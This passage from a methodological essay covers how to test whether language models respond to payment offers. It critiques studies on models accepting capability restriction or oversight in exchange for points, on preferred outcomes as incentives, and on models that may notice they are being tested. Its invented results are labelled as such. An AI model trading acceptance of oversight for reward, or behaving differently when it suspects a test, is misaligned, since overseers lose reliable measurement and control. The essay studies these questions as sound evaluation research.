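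Smaller differences are harder to judge. Where a model takes the points half the time, the difference between a rate from 50 calls and a rate from ten has a standard error of 17 percentage points. A switch point is more precise because it uses the responses at all the ranks. Gemini's switch point shifts by 1.42 ranks for capability restriction, which is about three standard errors, so the shift is probably real, although the researchers describe Gemini's responses as almost unchanged.

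They also treat GPT-5's results as partial support for the instrumental explanation, because the effect of capability restriction was no longer significant in the final round. But the slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16. The final round had a fifth as many calls, which makes standard errors about 2.2 times larger, so even an unchanged slope would have lost significance about half the time.

The larger problem is that the added sentence may not have changed the payoffs. The original prompt never mentions later rounds, so a model had little reason to answer as if there would be any. The experiment also used only one wording, so the shifts could be responses to an emphatic extra sentence. The change in GPT-4o's tolerance for oversight supports this explanation, because the number of remaining rounds should not have affected it. A control prompt with an equally emphatic but irrelevant sentence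 would show how much of the shift comes from wording. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 also need checking, because its final-round results for oversight match those for GPU reduction to the last digit. That could be a copying error, or the model may have given the same answers in both.

### Working harder for a preferred outcome

A payment can also be tested as an incentive, since a model might do better work when good work brings about an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first had the models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals or enacting different policies, and fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and, within each group, rose almost perfectly with the number saved, so the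 preferences were orderly by the usual tests.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

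| Comparison | How often the first version won | Model and task combinations with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The promised outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. An appeal for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, so the models were not already doing their best, but promising preferred outcomes brought no improvement over the ordinary prompt. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

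A small effect is still possible. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and the judges decided only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs, with the rest counted as ties.

The models may also not have believed the promise. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work from a prompt that promised nothing, which counts against this explanation because it suggests that they responded to outcomes in this format. But a trained aversion to harmful content could lower the quality of the work whether or not the model expected the sponsor to pay.

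*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer link between stated preferences and behaviour. Five older models rated how motivated they were to do each of a large set of tasks. In separate calls, they tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, and their ratings correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the judged quality of their work. This correlation is across different tasks, so it could arise because models give low ratings to tasks they do badly, such as counting to a billion. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

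The two studies agree more closely on payment. When Nahum and colleagues promised models $1,000 for completing one of two tasks, the models chose that task more often, but promised rewards had mixed effects on the quality of their work. Telling the models that a task was pointless reliably made their work worse. A threshold may therefore predict which offers a model accepts but not how well it does the work, which matters to a developer who wants to pay for careful work. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games, where models gave less weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than their answers to standard preference questions implied.

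### Misunderstanding and trained rules

A model that doesn't respond to a change in payoffs may have misunderstood it, or a trained rule may have overridden a preference the model would otherwise have acted on. Simple comprehension questions can't show which happened. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that five models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules of a game correctly. But it notes that the answers were numbers printed in the prompt, so the result shows only that the models could read the rules, "not that they can use them".

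A better check would require the model to use the payoffs. In the ultimatum game, a researcher could ask it to advise a player who wants only points, using the same nine offers and both payoffs for refusing. If the model advises refusing 33 when refusing earns 40, but accepts 33 when it plays, it understood the payoffs. The researcher should ask for this advice in separate calls, since working out the answer first could change how the model plays. For the final-round experiment, the researcher could ask how many more points the player can expect to earn after this choice. If the answer is none under both prompts, the extra sentence did not change anything the instrumental explanation depends on.

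Passing these checks rules out misunderstanding, but the model may still be following a trained rule or placing no value on points. Telling it to earn as many points as possible helps to separate these two explanations. If its threshold then moves to the profitable level, the model can act on the payoffs and had not been treating points as a goal. If the threshold does not move and the advice is still correct, a trained rule is more likely.

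Qwen3-8B may have accepted every offer out of a habit of agreeing. To test this separately, the researcher can reword the choice so that "accept" means taking the guaranteed 40 points. A model that compares payoffs would then accept when the other player offers 10 but not when the other player offers 50, while a model that merely agrees would accept in both cases.

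## An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

No single result can separate all four explanations, because each can account for some dips and some disagreement between replicates. The experiment therefore combines several tests, and the results expected under each explanation are given below.

| Test | Stable preference with noise | No stable preference | Several preferences | Consistent preference that reverses |
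|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate disagreement | Highest near the threshold | High or low at any offer | Can stay high across a wide range of offers | Highest where the curve crosses one half, including at the dip |
| Small fall | Chance, or noise that grows with the stakes | Likely, at an unpredictable offer | Real only if the weights shift with the offer | Possible |
| Fall through one half | Ruled out if noise is symmetric | Possible at any offer | Only if the weights shift | Possible, at a predictable offer |
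| Change of wording | Threshold stays | Threshold and dips move | Curve stays unless the wording changes the weights | Dip stays at the same offer |
| Credible offer | Little effect, unless doubt was adding noise | No consistent effect | Dip shrinks if a suspicious preference loses weight | Dip shrinks if the model suspected a trick |
| Change of payoffs | Threshold moves as the payoffs require | No consistent shift | Each preference's threshold moves | Threshold moves, unless a trained rule sets it |

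The most informative results are whether the acceptance rate falls from above one half to below it as the offer rises, and whether it still does so when the wording changes. If the fall recurs, symmetric noise can't explain it, and if it recurs at the same offer in many wordings, an accident of phrasing can't either. The explanations in the last two columns are the hardest to tell apart, because a mixture of preferences that shifts towards suspicion at $10,000 produces nearly the same answers as a single preference that includes suspicion of a $10,000 offer.

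### The design

The invented experiment in the first section serves as the pilot. It put the threshold at about $32 and suggested a dip at $10,000. Its six offers, from $1 to $100,000, are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale and already lie on both sides of the threshold. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also spaced its prices logarithmically, with ten levels between one and two times the original price. Steps this narrow help estimate the threshold precisely, but a search for reversals also needs offers far above it.

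The main experiment uses 25 new wordings of the offer for each of two instruments. The first asks the model to accept or decline. The second shows it a message containing the offer and asks for a written reply, which software then classifies. The instruments should be of different kinds because Hung found that similar ones agreed closely, while different ones often didn't. Asking the model for a price would also help check the threshold, but it can't show a reversal.

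| Part of the experiment | Offers | Calls per wording at each offer | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or decline | All six | 8 | 1,200 |
| Written reply | All six | 8 | 1,200 |
| Accept, decline, "equal" or "depends" | All six | 2 | 300 |
| Independent party already holds the money | $1,000 and $10,000 | 8 | 400 |
| Die roll sets the amount, and a version in which the payer chooses it | $1,000 and $10,000 | 8 in each version | 800 |
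| $500 for declining | All six | 4 | 600 |
| Choice between $100 and $1,000 for the same task | None | 4 | 100 |

The 4,600 calls are a modest number, since Hung made 11,528 in 102 minutes. Each call is a fresh conversation at temperature 1. Half the calls with listed options use one order and half use the other, because a model may settle a near-tie by position. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but picked the same option in both orders when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. A researcher who used only one order would have mistaken the $3,000 answer for a firm preference.

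The neutral options go in separate calls because they can change the result. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that when GPT-4o answered on a four-point scale, it ranked countries by the value of their citizens' lives, but it valued those lives equally once it could give a neutral answer. The choice between $100 and $1,000 checks whether the model picks an obviously better option. A model that often fails this check is ignoring the amounts or answering by position, so its acceptance curve would mean little.

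A program should shuffle all the calls and run half of them on one day and half about a week later. *The Dice Roll Method* warns that changes in a model over time look like noise in data collected at one time, so a study has to test for them. Hung ran every combination of model, instrument and outcome once before repeating any, which limits the damage if a run stops early. But Hung collected all the data on one date through one service, so the study could not measure drift.

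Much of this follows general guidance on evaluating models. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends repeated trials, power analysis and small trial runs. It also recommends separating the data used to refine prompts from the data used for final results, so this experiment does not reuse the pilot's wording. The guidance covers tests of capability and explicitly excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, so applying it to offers is an extrapolation.

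### How many calls to make

Suppose the true acceptance rate falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂. With independent calls, the number needed at each offer for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in a two-sided test at the 5% level is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| True fall | Independent calls at each offer |
|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.70 | 59 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 197 |
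| 0.95 to 0.93 | 2,210 |
| 0.50 to 0.48 | 9,804 |

The researcher should decide in advance the smallest fall that would matter. A developer planning to offer a model a deal has little reason to make nearly 20,000 calls to detect a difference of two percentage points. The number of calls needed to show that a rate is below one half is calculated separately. It is 47 if the true rate is 0.30 and 194 if it is 0.40.

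Calls that share a wording are not independent evidence about other wordings. Even a weak correlation between runs can raise the number needed. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) would have needed 97 runs per group if all runs were independent, but needed 164 after allowing for a correlation of 0.077 among ten runs about the same fact. Correlations are often far higher. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding test. In *GYROval* (2026), which gave models short scenarios about cultural values, the median correlation was 0.985, so between 6,338 and 11,200 answers per model carried about as much information as 227 independent ones.

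More repeats can't overcome this. For the most correlated model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of each item were equivalent to 1.116 independent ratings, and twenty were equivalent to 1.123. The limit for any number of ratings is 1.130, which is one divided by the correlation.

An offer experiment can avoid part of the problem by using the same wordings at every offer. A phrase that makes the model more willing to accept both $1,000 and $10,000 by the same amount then cancels out of the difference. What remains is the variation between wordings in the size of the fall. If its standard deviation is *τ*, and the researcher makes *n* calls at each offer with each of *J* wordings, the average fall has variance

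*τ*²/*J* + *σ*²/(*Jn*),

where *σ*² is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) at the two offers, or about 0.30 for rates of 0.9 and 0.7. With a fixed budget, *Jn* is constant, so the second term stays the same however the researcher divides the calls. Only the first term changes, and it shrinks as wordings are added. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) proves a similar result for the choice between more test items and more repeats.

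The table shows the standard error of the fall, in percentage points, for 200 calls at each offer and an assumed *τ* of 0.15.

| Wordings | Calls per wording at each offer | Standard error | Standard error with unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 40 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 8 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

With one wording, making more than 200 calls would barely reduce the error further. Using 25 wordings instead of one cuts the standard error by two thirds without adding calls. Going from 25 to 100 helps much less and requires writing and checking 75 more wordings.

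*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest fall that this design can reliably detect, allowing for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few cases. With 25 wordings and eight calls each, the smallest detectable fall is about 14 percentage points. Doubling the calls per wording lowers this to 12 points, and doubling the wordings instead lowers it to 10. Testing whether a credible offer shrinks the fall is harder because it compares two falls, each with its own error, so the smallest detectable change is about 20 points.

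The value of *τ* has to come from a pilot with several wordings, because wording doesn't always matter much. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in a set of safety ratings and 2.7% in a multiple-choice knowledge test. Those tests consist mostly of clear-cut cases or questions with a correct answer, so offers near a threshold may be more sensitive to wording. Repeating calls did little to reduce error in his data too. On the knowledge test, making each call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as dividing the same budget according to the pilot's results.

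*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) allows researchers to justify the number of repeats by a power analysis or by monitoring the results until they settle. A power analysis is safer when looking for reversals, because a researcher who checks the data after every batch and stops when a dip looks significant will find too many false reversals.

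### The analysis, in order

The researcher first estimates an acceptance curve for each instrument by averaging the rates for the 25 wordings at each offer. To get confidence intervals, the researcher resamples whole wordings rather than single answers, then estimates the threshold from the same resampled curves.

The second step is to test for real reversals, using the isotonic fit and bootstrap described earlier. The simulated data must include the variation between wordings, or the researcher will mistake that variation for a reversal. Because the pilot suggested a fall at $10,000, the researcher can also specify the fall from $1,000 to $10,000 in advance and test it on the new data without correcting for a search across amounts. Each test should use a cut-off of 2.5% if a fall under either instrument would count as a finding, or 5% if the fall must appear under both.

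*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* counts a reversal of preference as supported only when two estimates have confidence intervals on opposite sides of zero. Stronger claims here could use the same standard, which would require one interval wholly above one half at $1,000 and another wholly below it at $10,000.

Third, a hierarchical model separates the influences on the answers. One version is

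logit P(accept) = *β*(*x*, *k*) + *u*(*w*) + *z*(*w*, *x*) + *o* + *d*,

where the logit is the log-odds. *β*(*x*, *k*) is the level for offer *x* under instrument *k*, and it may fall as the offer rises. *u*(*w*) is the effect of wording *w* at every offer, *z*(*w*, *x*) is its additional effect at offer *x* alone, and *o* and *d* are the effects of option order and day. The model treats *u* and *z* as random draws and estimates how widely each one varies. If *z* varies little compared with the differences in *β*, the shape of the curve survives rewording. If it varies more than they do, the view that there is no stable preference gains support. Two instruments are too few to estimate how instruments in general vary, so the model gives each its own fixed levels.

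Software for such models exists. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a Bayesian version designed to remain stable with fewer than 20 observations per test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, uses related models. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises that work, separates an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An offer study needs the same distinction, because a fall measured precisely for 25 wordings may still be uncertain for other wordings.

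In the last step, the researcher compares how well three descriptions of the curve predict answers to new wordings: a single monotonic curve, a mixture of monotonic curves with fixed weights, and a curve that may fall. The researcher fits each one to 20 wordings, predicts the answers to the other five, and repeats this until every wording has been held out. Chawla and colleagues held out pairs of items but not wordings, so their test didn't show whether the orderings they found would predict answers to a new prompt.

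This comparison can show that a curve with a dip predicts the answers better than one that never falls. It is much worse at detecting a mixture of two preferences. A mixture can look like a single gradual curve if its weights are the same at every offer, and it can fit any dip if the weights can change freely between offers. To test whether the weights change, the researcher can have someone who can't see the answers sort the model's reasoning by whether it raises a suspicion of fraud. If the dip comes from a shift between two preferences, acceptance should rise with the offer within each group, and the share of suspicious reasoning should jump at $10,000. A single preference could also produce this result if the model's suspicion of fraud varies between calls.

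### Refusals and unreadable answers

Following Hung's practice, the researcher should classify every response before calculating any rate, because declining an offer is different from declining to answer the question. The categories in this experiment are acceptance, declining the offer, a neutral or conditional answer, refusal to take part, unreadable text and technical failure. The program can rerun calls that failed for technical reasons. The acceptance rate is the share of all completed calls, including those with refusals or unreadable text, in which the model clearly accepted.

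Dropping the other responses can bias the curve because their frequency may depend on the offer. In *AMEL* (2026), which studied how earlier messages affect models' judgements, 7.09% of 84,088 answers could not be read as yes or no, and the rate differed significantly between conditions. Most of these unreadable answers came from two models that gave long conditional answers, such as ones beginning "This depends on". If such answers became more common at $10,000, dropping them would hide the change the experiment was designed to detect.

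Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers because ties would have prevented them from building the dense rankings they needed. An acceptance curve doesn't require a dense ranking, so neutral answers can remain a separate category. The researcher should also report any wording that produced no usable answers. In *GYROval*, this happened 38 times in English, all from four of the systems tested.

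*AMEL* also recalculated its main result under the two most extreme assumptions about the unreadable answers. For a reversal, the strictest assumption counts every unreadable answer as declining at $1,000 and as accepting at $10,000. If acceptance still falls between the two offers, the researcher's handling of unreadable answers can't explain the fall. If it doesn't, the fall may still be real, because the assumption is implausibly harsh, but the researcher should then report the range of results.

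### What to record and report

Before the main run, the researcher should register the offers, wordings, sample size, main comparison and rules for unclear answers. Hung recorded predictions and analysis rules in the study's own repository, which is useful but weaker than registration with a third party. The International Network describes a further step, drafting the report of results before testing begins.

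The published report should give the rate for every wording and offer as well as the averages, with confidence intervals and the size of any fall. Readers need the exact prompts, model version, provider, dates, temperature, reasoning setting and full logs. The International Network also asks evaluators to report when a model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested, and warns that a model may be aware of this without mentioning it. This matters more than usual here because one proposed cause of reversals is the model's belief that an offer is a test.

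### Two invented outcomes

The table shows two invented results for the accept-or-decline instrument, with 200 calls at each offer.

| Offer | Acceptances, first outcome | Acceptances, second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| $10 | 44 (22%) | 42 (21%) |
| $100 | 152 (76%) | 154 (77%) |
| $1,000 | 188 (94%) | 186 (93%) |
| $10,000 | 184 (92%) | 68 (34%) |
| $100,000 | 192 (96%) | 140 (70%) |

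In the first outcome, the rate falls by two percentage points between $1,000 and $10,000, compared with 40 in the pilot. Suppose the size of the fall has a standard deviation of 13 points across wordings, which is about what eight calls per wording would produce by chance. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a rise of three points to a fall of seven. If the true rates at the two amounts were equal, more than a fifth of experiments would still show a fall of at least two points.

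The threshold is about $33. Suppose also that two replicates of the same wording disagree 35% of the time at $100. If every wording had a true acceptance rate of 76%, replicates would disagree 36.5% of the time, so the wordings' true rates vary modestly, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. On a curve this steep, roughly two thirds of the wordings would have thresholds between $20 and $50. Suppose finally that when declining pays $500, acceptance drops to 2% at $100 and 60% at $1,000. The threshold would then be about $670.

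The researcher could report that acceptance rose with the offer, that the threshold was near $33 and changed when the model was offered a payment for declining, and that any fall in acceptance between $1,000 and $10,000 was probably no larger than seven points for wordings of this kind. These results fit a stable preference measured with noise. They would not show that the model has only one preference, because a fixed mixture of preferences with thresholds scattered around $33 could produce the same curve.

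In the second outcome, acceptance falls by 59 points between $1,000 and $10,000. Suppose it falls in all 25 wordings and on both days, and the size of the fall has a standard deviation of 24 points across wordings. The confidence interval for the fall is then 49 to 69 points. If the acceptance rate at $10,000 has a standard deviation of 22 points across wordings, its confidence interval is 25% to 43%, entirely below 50%. Acceptance in the written replies falls by a similar amount, from 89% to 37%.

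The best-fitting curve that never falls as the offer rises has to give $100, $1,000 and $10,000 the same acceptance rate, 68%. If five held-out wordings show the same rates as the rest, a curve that is allowed to fall makes their answers tens of millions of times more probable than this one does. Unclear responses don't change the conclusion. If 12 of the 200 calls at $10,000 were unclear, counting them all as acceptances would raise the rate there only to 40%.

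The researcher could now report that the model accepts $10,000 less often than $1,000 for this task, that the reversal recurs across wordings, days and two instruments, and that symmetric noise can't explain it. The other parts of the experiment help identify the cause. If acceptance of $10,000 rises to 82% when an independent party holds the money, while acceptance of $1,000 stays near 93%, doubt about payment probably caused most of the reversal. If acceptance of $10,000 stays near 34% both when an independent party holds the money and when a die sets the amount, a trained rule or an objection to being paid becomes more likely.

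Even the favourable result would not explain the partial recovery at $100,000. Suspicion could level off while the payment keeps growing, which could explain it, but the experiment tests the credible offer only at $1,000 and $10,000. The researcher should report the recovery as an open question and test it with new calls.
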